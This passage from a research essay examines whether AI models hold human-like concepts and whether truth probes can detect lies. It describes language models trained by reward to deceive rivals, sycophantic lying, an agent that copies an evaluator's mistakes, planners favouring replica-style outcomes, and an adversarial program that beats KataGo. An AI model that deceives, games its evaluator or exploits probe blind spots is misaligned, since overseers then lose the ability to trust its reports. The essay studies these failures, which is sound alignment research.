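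Freiesleben found little support for the idea that single neurons represent human concepts. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, so they turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to split a model's activations into more readable parts. Several results from 2026 favour going back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with those autoencoders.

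In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He had helped to propose the packing explanation and now thinks that he and others misread the evidence for it. The essay includes a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". According to passages quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In a leading language model, Cammarata also found a neuron that fired on "pr", strings of scrambled web address and some Bengali. The scrambled addresses decoded to "pr" words, so what looked like an alien mixture had a simple description.

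*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also tested their explanations by switching neurons off, which addresses Freiesleben's second condition.

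Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. That seems a fair complaint about some of Cammarata's examples, such as a neuron that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. With that many neurons, a person could understand each one and still lose track of what they compute together.

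Even allowing generously for loose definitions, these findings are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim about GPT-3. If the contents of language models were mostly untranslatable, we would not expect researchers to find short descriptions for most of the neurons they examine.

A concept can have a short description and still not be the one people first thought of. The most famous supposedly mixed neuron, in an early image network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked again and decided that it detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. If researchers had tested it only on cats and on things without a V, they would have called it a cat neuron, and the label would have fit every test. A V shape is also a human concept, but it disagrees with "cat" on every fox face.

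Rare exceptions can go unnoticed in language models too. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons can be described concisely and that their firing is predictable. It also describes a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. A description can omit such a mode and still be accurate on nearly all text. Most of the evidence about neurons therefore concerns familiar cases, although researchers can sometimes find part of the disagreement set by looking for what else makes a neuron fire.

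### Comparing models with people

Psychologists have long compared people's concepts by asking which things seem alike, and the same test works on a language model. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave it to 77 open models. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 everyday objects such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". They used each model's answers to place the objects on a 30-dimensional map, with similar objects close together. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each map to fit a human map that other researchers had built from 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people.

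The models' maps explained about 10–50% of the variation in the human map. Models with instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, were clearly closer to the human map than those without it. Larger models were also closer (a correlation of 0.45), but size was not a significant predictor once Studdiford and colleagues accounted for the other differences between models. These results show no sign of the divergence Gao predicts, though that prediction is mainly about far more capable systems.

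The study measures how concepts relate to one another, whereas our definition of a near-human concept depends on judgments about which things the concept applies to. Two people can agree on exactly which animals are lions and still disagree about whether a lion is more like a parrot or a taxi, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model is wrong about half of all lions. All 128 objects are also familiar, so the study does not test how models apply concepts to unfamiliar ones.

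The gap is larger for abstract concepts. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, each model listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and word association. They checked whether models and people drew on the same categories for the same words. The best model reached a correlation of about 0.37 with people, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Models gave more word associations than people did and said less about feelings. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the corresponding correlations were 0.33 and 0.91.

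The gap between models and people shrank when Chlapanis and colleagues directly asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as emotion, morality and colour. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better at the ratings but not at listing properties freely. The researchers also found internal features in Gemma models that track some of these dimensions, and strengthening a feature made the models list more properties related to its dimension.

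These results suggest that a model can contain a fairly human-like concept but not use it unless asked. This is the hopeful case for truthful reporting, where the model has both *m* and *h* and has to answer with *h*. The results also complicate the natural abstraction hypothesis. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so they seem to have converged on a pattern that differs from ours. Shared training text might explain this convergence just as well as the structure of the world would.

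Again, the words are all familiar, and newer slang is only slightly less so. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on idioms and Gen Z slang, models agree with people less than people agree with each other. GPT-4 came closest of the models tested, but it is several generations old.

### Chess with the pieces shuffled

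To test whether a concept stays human-like off-distribution, researchers need new cases that people can still label, and chess provides them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained three kinds of probe to read six strategic concepts from its activations, using positions that experts had already labelled. They then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions they had collected, 40 for each concept, with labels from strong players. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank, so memorised openings are useless but the strategic ideas still apply.

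The results for the most accurate kind of probe, in per cent, were:

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 11.1 |

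Lomasov and colleagues summarise the fall as 10–20%, but their detailed figures are mostly smaller, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe and averaging 7.6. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract grasp of the concepts.

They also compared layers and found that probe accuracy reached up to 85% in the early layers and fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, not far above guessing if the test is balanced. They interpret this as a drift from human-like to alien thinking, but there is a simpler explanation. The early layers are close to the raw board, so a probe might read off where the pawns are whether or not the network uses "pawn play in the centre". The late layers have to produce a move, and may discard information that is no longer needed. Probes address only Freiesleben's first condition, so they cannot show which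 concepts the network uses to play at either depth.

Of these comparisons with human concepts, this one comes closest to testing a disagreement set, but its result is hard to interpret because the model's rating falls from about 2750 in standard chess towards amateur level in Chess960. A near-human concept is most worrying when a system stays competent in a new situation while using the wrong concept, whereas this model may simply have been confused. The probes might also have learned features of standard openings that happened to accompany each concept. Training new probes on Chess960 positions did not raise accuracy overall, but with only 40 examples per concept, that is weak evidence either way.

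The pattern across concepts somewhat supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. "Control of the centre" had the smallest fall with all three kinds of probe, and the centre of the board is in the same place in both games, wherever the pieces start.

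## Why correct answers in training do not show which concept is reported

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault trains a reporter on 10,000 labelled cases, none of which involves a replica. The owner thinks of the labels as recording whether *h*, "my diamond is in the vault", is true. They record equally well whether *m*, "a stone with this make-up is in the vault", is true, because the two concepts agree on all 10,000 cases. The training algorithm receives only the cases and the labels, so with the same starting weights and order of examples, training toward *h* and training toward *m* are the same computation and produce the same reporter.

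That reporter will still give a definite answer when a thief brings in a replica. The answer will depend on the network's architecture, its starting weights and how the algorithm selects among solutions that fit equally well, and not on which concept the owner had in mind.

The second premise, that a match on the training data does not show which concept a model has, is therefore hard to deny when the match is perfect. But it could matter very little if tests usually detected a wrong concept or if training nearly always produced the right one.

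### What a clean test record is worth

If the two concepts disagree on 0.1% of cases, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 random tests will include none of those cases. A 95% chance of including at least one requires roughly 3,000 tests.

A record with no wrong answers can still be evidence for *h*. If the owner starts out thinking that *h* and *m* are equally likely, 1,000 correct answers should raise the probability of *h* to about 73%, since a reporter using *h* would always get all 1,000 right and one using *m* would do so 37% of the time. But if nobody uses a replica in the test cases, both reporters always pass, and the probability stays at 50% however many tests the owner runs.

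This assumes that the grader knows the right answer, and with secret swaps the grader often won't. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a swap and the grader notices one swap in ten. The grader marks the unnoticed swaps "yes", which agrees with *m* and counts against *h*. A reporter using *m* then has about a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 tests without a recorded mistake, and one using *h* has about a 41% chance. A perfect score would be evidence, by a little over two to one, that the reporter uses *m*, the wrong concept.

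### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training.

They describe the environment as a diagram of variables, with arrows for causes, and add one node for the agent's answer and another for its reward. The developers can observe only some of the variables, and the reward cannot depend directly on the others. An honest answer is the one the agent considers most probable. In one example, an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns from the labels. Every training label is accurate, but the AI later has to judge code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

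The proof compares two possible rewards, *U* for answers that match the best available guess at the truth and *Ũ* for answers that match the engineer's verdict.

1. The engineer is always right in training, so the same answers earn the most under *U* and under *Ũ*.
2. Consider an agent that always does as well as possible by *Ũ*, in training and everywhere else. Its training score under *U* is perfect too.
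3. If training might produce any agent with a perfect score, it might produce this one.
4. When the agent meets code that fools the engineer, it gives the engineer's wrong verdict, although it could have worked out the right one.

This agent is ARC's human simulator, with any evaluator in place of the human.

The argument assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside, and that every question refers to one of those variables. It also assumes that the evaluator never errs in training but errs somewhere outside it. Step 3 further requires the training strategy to be "indifferent" among agents with perfect scores. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either.

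The result depends mainly on the indifference assumption. If training might produce any perfect scorer, the proof only has to show that a dishonest one exists, which follows quickly from the identical-labels argument. The abstract states the result for any strategy that depends only on behaviour, but the formal theorem covers only indifferent strategies. The theorem would not apply to a developer who knew that some algorithm always picks the honest agent from among the perfect scorers. It also might not apply to one who gave feedback on the network's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work.

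The words "with certainty" also mean that the theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce a human simulator. It holds whether that happens once in a billion runs or in nearly every run. The theorem rules out a certain kind of guarantee, and judging how worried to be requires other evidence.

Friedl and colleagues also cover the case of a grader who overlooks swaps. If the grader makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent with a perfect score reproduces the grader's answers, including the mistakes. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

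The theorem rests on a more general lemma, which applies directly to near-human concepts. The lemma covers any two goals that agree throughout training and differ later, so *U* could reward reporting *h* and *Ũ* could reward reporting *m*. If training includes no replicas, the same steps show that an indifferent strategy might produce a reporter that uses *m*. The theorem about evaluators assumes an evaluator who eventually makes a mistake, but the replica problem arises without one. Even an owner who could see every fact in the world would give labels that fit both *h* and *m* on a training set without replicas.

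This extension assumes that the model holds both concepts, since the agent and the developers must share their variables. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean for a model to answer honestly about *h* if nothing in its picture of the world corresponds to *h*.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's past behaviour can be used to derive bounds on what it will do in unfamiliar environments, assuming that a model of the world guides its actions. But as Friedl and colleagues point out, that analysis considers only substitute goals that stay correlated with the intended one when the environment changes. It therefore doesn't cover a thief who always leaves a replica, because this breaks the correlation between *m* and *h*.

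### An experiment with allies and rivals

A probe is a very small reporter, and it can show the ambiguity in a setting where researchers know every right answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game with a secret bit, a value of 0 or 1. The prompt gives a language model the bit, for instance by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Under the rules, the model must tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It must reply with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial (for example, L for 0 and K for 1), so that no letter always stands for the same bit.

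The true bit and the prescribed answer always match with an ally and always differ with a rival. A probe trained on ally trials to detect the true bit therefore gets exactly the same labels as one trained to detect the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this agreement "perfect aliasing". If ally trials are the training distribution, "the prescribed answer is 1" counts as a near-human version of "the bit is 1", and every rival trial is in the disagreement set.

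Jayabahu trained an open model, Gemma-2-9B, to play the game by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for misleading a rival, and lost points for doing the reverse. After training, it lied to rivals on every trial. Jayabahu then fitted a probe to the model's final-layer activations on ally trials only. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC for the true bit averaged 0.006 over three training runs, which means it ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse. The prescribed answer on those trials is the opposite of the true bit, so the same scores give an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, its AUROC on the same rival trials was 1.000.

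A linear probe could still read the bit perfectly, and the ally-only probe had tracked something else. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

The same comparison in other models gave these results:

| Model | Share of rivals misled | AUROC, fitted on allies only | AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
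| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told in the prompt to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, training had failed. The model gave every rival the same value whatever the bit was, so it misled about half of them by accident. In those rows, the ally-only probe mostly tracked the true bit. The same fitting procedure therefore produced nearly opposite probes in different models, so the ally labels do not determine what the probe tracks, in practice or in principle.

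The outcome also depended on which layer Jayabahu probed. In the models that lied reliably, the ally-only probe read the true bit perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed only later. In one Gemma run, its accuracy began to collapse at layer 26 of 42. The prescribed answer may be more prominent in later layers because they prepare the reply. Jayabahu reports a similar earlier finding by Mallen and colleagues, who trained models to make errors for "Bob". They found that a probe fitted where the model is truthful could be reading either the correct answer or the coming output. Probes at middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those at later layers sometimes followed the output.

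The clearest demonstration does not involve reinforcement learning. Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 15 differently worded instructions. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it fixed, and fitted a fresh probe on ally trials for each other wording. Under one wording, the fixed and fresh probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the ally trials alone could not distinguish them. On the same rival trials, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the fresh one 0.080.

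### What the game leaves out

The main limitation is that the prompt contains the bit, so a probe that recovers it might be detecting a copy of the prompt carried through the model rather than what the model represents as true. The owner of the vault wants to know something that the predictor had to infer.

Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". A probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000. When the prompt states the bit, a probe can read it by layer 4, so the probe for the inferred bit was probably not just picking up a word copied from the prompt. But no model that Jayabahu tested lied reliably about an inferred bit, and three attempts to train one to do so by reward failed. In one run where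 the model misled just over half its rivals, the ally-only probe fell to 0.374, which agrees with the main result but is much weaker.

The comparison between probes is also somewhat uneven. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, as well as rival trials with correct labels. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers or keep the probe's scores on held-out ally trials. The score of 1.000 therefore shows that the bit was readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The model may also make little use of what the probe reads. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

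Even a probe that distinguishes the truth from the prescribed answer may still track a concept that is not quite truth. Jayabahu froze a probe fitted on both allies and rivals in the stated-bit game and applied it to the inferred-bit game, where its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. The rival trials had ruled out one wrong concept but not others.

### When truth probes transfer

Truth is a convenient concept for studying this because people know whether many sentences are true, including sentences very different from a probe's training examples. A probe that has learned truth should classify those sentences correctly too.

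Bajwa and Poesio recount that Levinstein and Herrmann found that truthfulness probes failed on sentences with "not", which led Marks and Tegmark to suggest that such probes might detect "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later examined this failure layer by layer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on sentences without negation, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated sentences.

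A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way. It would give a high score to both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false, because Paris and France belong together. In sentences without "not", the city and country belong together exactly when the sentence is true.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the difference between true and false sentences lay along a direction that flips when a sentence is negated, and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the difference and the steady one for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the steady direction dominated and the probes handled negation well. Training on the same sentences and labels therefore produced probes for a wrong concept in the earlier layers and for something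 much closer to truth in the middle layers.

Other failures persisted in later layers. A probe trained on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. This may be because the model can check a list of two without really counting. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did badly on sums with two or three. Poulis and colleagues tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

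Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) worked mainly with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they largely failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of around 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user then expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie.

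A probe trained on this inverted kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. Some of this reversal comes from the labels, because every honest statement in the inverted data is literally false. A probe that learned to detect literal falsehood would fit that data perfectly and then score 0 on ordinary truths, while a probe that learned "this is what the user expects" could do well on both. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe learned a mixture of the two, leaning towards literal falsehood. In most ordinary data, true statements are also the ones the user expects, so success there does not show which of the two a probe detects.

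When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of lie together, it worked well on all of them. So there was a direction that fit the labels for every kind, but training on a single kind had not found it. This is encouraging for someone who already has labelled examples of every kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds.

### How to read a success or a failure

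Other studies have had mixed results when testing probes on new datasets. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and found that they did not generalize to eight other datasets. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

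*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks mostly point in nearly unrelated directions and concludes that no universal "geometry of truth" exists. Ying and colleagues object that ordinary angles are a misleading way to compare these probes. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably in fewer than 100, so two probes can differ greatly in dimensions that hardly affect their scores. A measure that discounts those dimensions predicted transfer between tasks with R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for ordinary angles. I think this explains the angles better, but it does not remove the failures of transfer.

 

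*Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on sentences about cities and on Spanish–English translations, with negated versions of both, and then froze it. Including the negated sentences ruled out the "belongs together" concept. In 15 models, the direction separated new true and false statements with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00, and further training of the models did not degrade it. Despite these high AUROCs, a cut-off strict enough to pass only 1% of false statements typically passed only half of the true ones.

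In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) took more care than most to exclude shortcuts. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered "yes" every time. Probes trained on other logical structures still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC was still about 0.90 when the invalid conclusion used essentially the same words as the valid one, which a probe for familiar vocabulary could not achieve. But they also found that when researchers use a rule of thumb to label answers as correct, the rule can create a signal that passes tests of transfer. If a shortcut is present in both the training data and the new data, a probe that relies on it will transfer as well as one that tracks truth.

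A drop towards chance on new data may mean only that the new cases are harder. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small networks on a statistical task for which the best achievable probe score is known exactly. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best achievable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. Relative to the best achievable score, the probe did about as well as before, so the drop did not show that the networks had stopped representing the quantity. A score well below chance, such as Jayabahu's 0.006 or the near-zero scores on negated sentences, is much better evidence of a different concept, because missing information cannot reverse a ranking so consistently.

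The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) sought to build probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and they needed both new designs and more varied training data to get broad coverage.

### Does training favour the right concept anyway?

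In practice, networks tend to settle on some solutions rather than others, and a language model already has many concepts when its later training starts. If "true" is one of them and is simpler than its rivals, a reporter may well learn to report it without any examples from the disagreement set.

The transfer results support this reply. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, it separated true from false statements about cities, including negated ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96, which rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. Sums and statements about cities have almost nothing in common on the surface, so a probe guided only by its training labels would be very unlikely to transfer this well.

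Simplicity is a less reliable guide. The procedures that produced the probes in Jayabahu's game and in the negation study both penalise large weights, a common way of preferring simple solutions. Such a penalty favours whichever feature stands out most in the activations. That feature was the prescribed answer at the final layer of a model that reliably lies to rivals, and something that flips with "not" in the early layers of Llama. In the vault, too, *m* may well be the simpler concept, because a reporter can apply it knowing only what the stone is like now, whereas *h* also requires knowing the stone's history.

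Pretraining is a better reason to expect a reporter to report the truth, because it gives models a use for the distinction between truth and falsehood long before anyone trains a reporter. But pretraining also teaches models other concepts that fit the reporter's training data. A model trained on enough text to represent what an owner means by "my diamond" can also predict what a guard would say on seeing a replica, and a reporter could learn to report either one.

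Later training can also undo part of the advantage. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original models, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter assistant and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. The original figure was already mediocre, and chat training moved sycophantic lies further from other kinds of lies.

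Even if a model has a general truth direction, it may not rely on it. When Ying and colleagues pushed the smaller Llama's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model usually favoured correct answers slightly more, whereas pushing along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of the specific ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

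These tendencies can shift the odds considerably. If the owner concluded from the transfer studies that *h* was nine times as likely as *m*, then passing 1,000 correctly graded tests, with replicas in 0.1% of cases, would raise the probability of *h* from 90% to about 96%. If no test involved a replica, the probability would stay at 90%. The nine-to-one estimate would also come from studies of sums, cities and exam questions, for which people already had the answers. To distinguish *h* from *m* more reliably, the owner needs trustworthy labels for cases on which they differ.

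## How optimization finds the cases where concepts differ

If a reporter's concept is wrong in one case in a thousand, and cases arrive at random, the reporter will give one wrong answer in a thousand, which many owners could accept. The third premise is that cases will not arrive at random, because new situations and optimization will produce cases in the disagreement set, *D*, far more often than the training data did. Events in the world determine how often new situations fall in *D*, while the effect of optimization depends on how the cases in *D* score.

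### New cases and selected cases

The surgeons who first transplanted hearts were not looking for flaws in the old concept of death, and most other changes in medicine left that concept as reliable as before. Changes like these, made for other reasons, may produce cases in *D* often, rarely or never.

A planner is different because it picks plans by their scores, and a wrong concept can raise a plan's score. Suppose the SmartVault draws *n* plans at random from a pool in which 0.1% fall in *D*, then carries out the one with the highest score. If plans in *D* always outscore the rest, the chosen plan comes from *D* whenever the draw includes at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If scores are unrelated to membership of *D*, the probability that the chosen plan is in *D* stays at 0.1% for any *n*. The middle column of the table shows an intermediate case, where 1% of all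 plans tie for the top score and a tenth of those are in *D*.

| Plans compared | *D* unrelated to score | A tenth of top-scoring plans in *D* | *D* always scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 99.995% |

In a large search, *D*'s share of the highest-scoring plans matters far more than its share of all plans.

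Picking the best of *n* randomly sampled plans makes any kind of plan at most *n* times as common as it was in the pool. If the pool resembles the training data and only one plan in a million is in *D*, the best of 1,000 will come from *D* at most once in 1,000 searches. But many searches improve each plan on the basis of the last. This limit doesn't apply to them, and they can reach plans that random sampling would almost never produce.

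Selection also treats the two kinds of cases in *D* differently. Suppose the model's concept *m* wrongly gives "no" whenever the diamond is dusty. A planner looking for a confident "yes" will avoid plans that leave the diamond dusty, so the owner loses some good options but gets no false reassurance. The dangerous cases are those where *m* gives "yes" and the human concept *h* gives "no", because the planner can select them and falsely reassure the owner.

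In the vault example, *h* is true when the owner's undamaged diamond is in the vault, and *m* is true when a stone with the diamond's exact make-up is there. Any plan that achieves *h* also achieves *m*, but swapping in a replica achieves only *m*. The best plan for *m* is therefore at least as likely to succeed as the best plan for *h*, which gives us some reason to expect plans that achieve only *m* to rank near the top. Suppose the best plan for stopping thieves works 98% of the time, while letting them escape and putting a replica on the pedestal results in a matching stone there 99.9% of the time. A planner that scores plans by the probability of *m* will choose the replica. If making a perfect replica were harder than stopping a thief, the same planner would keep the diamond safe.

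### Goodhart's law at the extremes

The last column of the table describes a version of Goodhart's law in which a measure that tracks a goal well over its ordinary range stops tracking it at extreme values. Among a clinic's ordinary patients, a lower resting heart rate tends to go with better fitness, but a search for the lowest possible heart rate would select dead people, because their heart rate is zero.

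Goodhart's law has a milder form that involves only noise. If a plan's score is its true value plus a random error, the top-scoring plan will usually be worse than its score suggests. It will still tend to be better than average, so searching harder is usually worth it. But if the highest scores stop tracking true value, searching harder can make the outcome worse. In the last column, the top-scoring plan is nearly always good when chosen from 10 plans but almost never when chosen from 10,000.

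In a comment Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky expects current methods to produce an AI whose goals are partly right on the training distribution but have a maximum somewhere very different outside it. He does not expect a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not music. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would probably produce a world without value to us. But he points out that the standard arguments for this also apply to slight differences between one person's values and another's. Anyone who finds the conclusion implausible for people has to explain why AI is different. Carlsmith suggests that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

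The arithmetic only shows what would happen if the errors scored well. Testing whether they do in practice requires a system that is very good at its task, a concept whose correct application people can check, and someone who searches hard for mistakes. Research on the board game Go has had all three.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Good players can judge long before a capture whether a group is safe. When each player is trying to capture the other's group, safety often depends on which group has more liberties.

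KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each player is to win. A search then plays out possible continuations, and its size is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions searched before each move. Even without search, the 2022 network was about as good as a top-100 European player, and at 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

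Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program with the sole aim of beating KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could place stones and pass like any other player, but it could also query KataGo's network about any position while planning its moves. As it improved, it faced later versions of KataGo and then versions with more search.

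The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a hand-written rule that left KataGo about as strong as before, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games against an unpatched KataGo with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

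The new adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by coaxing it into building a large group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then capturing the ring. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

The trick doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned it by studying the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. People have since used the same idea against several other leading Go programs.

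KataGo's judgement of whether a group is safe is a good example of a near-human concept. It agrees with strong players on nearly every group in ordinary play but is badly wrong about some large ring-shaped groups. The rules settle who is right, because the group is either captured or not. Wu published KataGo in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it for years without anyone exploiting the flaw, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

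### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested how a network could learn a concept with this flaw. KataGo's network is mainly convolutional, so in most steps each point on the board combines information only from itself and its neighbours. Information about a distant part of a group has to travel from point to point over many steps. A natural way for the network to count liberties is to add each stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total on to the other side.

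For example, suppose three stones lie in a row, with two, one and two liberties of their own. The left stone passes on 2, the middle stone adds its 1 and passes on 3, and the right stone adds its 2 to get 5, the correct total. The method also works from right to left, and on a group with branches, provided that no branch joins another.

A ring of 24 stones around a five-by-five area might have only two liberties, both next to the same stone. That stone passes on a count of 2. The other 23 stones have no liberties to add, so after a full lap the count comes back as 2, and the first stone adds its own two liberties again to make 4. After a second lap, the count is 6. If the stones inside the ring have four liberties, the ring is losing the race by two to four, but the network's count shows it winning by six to four. A planner using that count would treat defending the ring as unnecessary.

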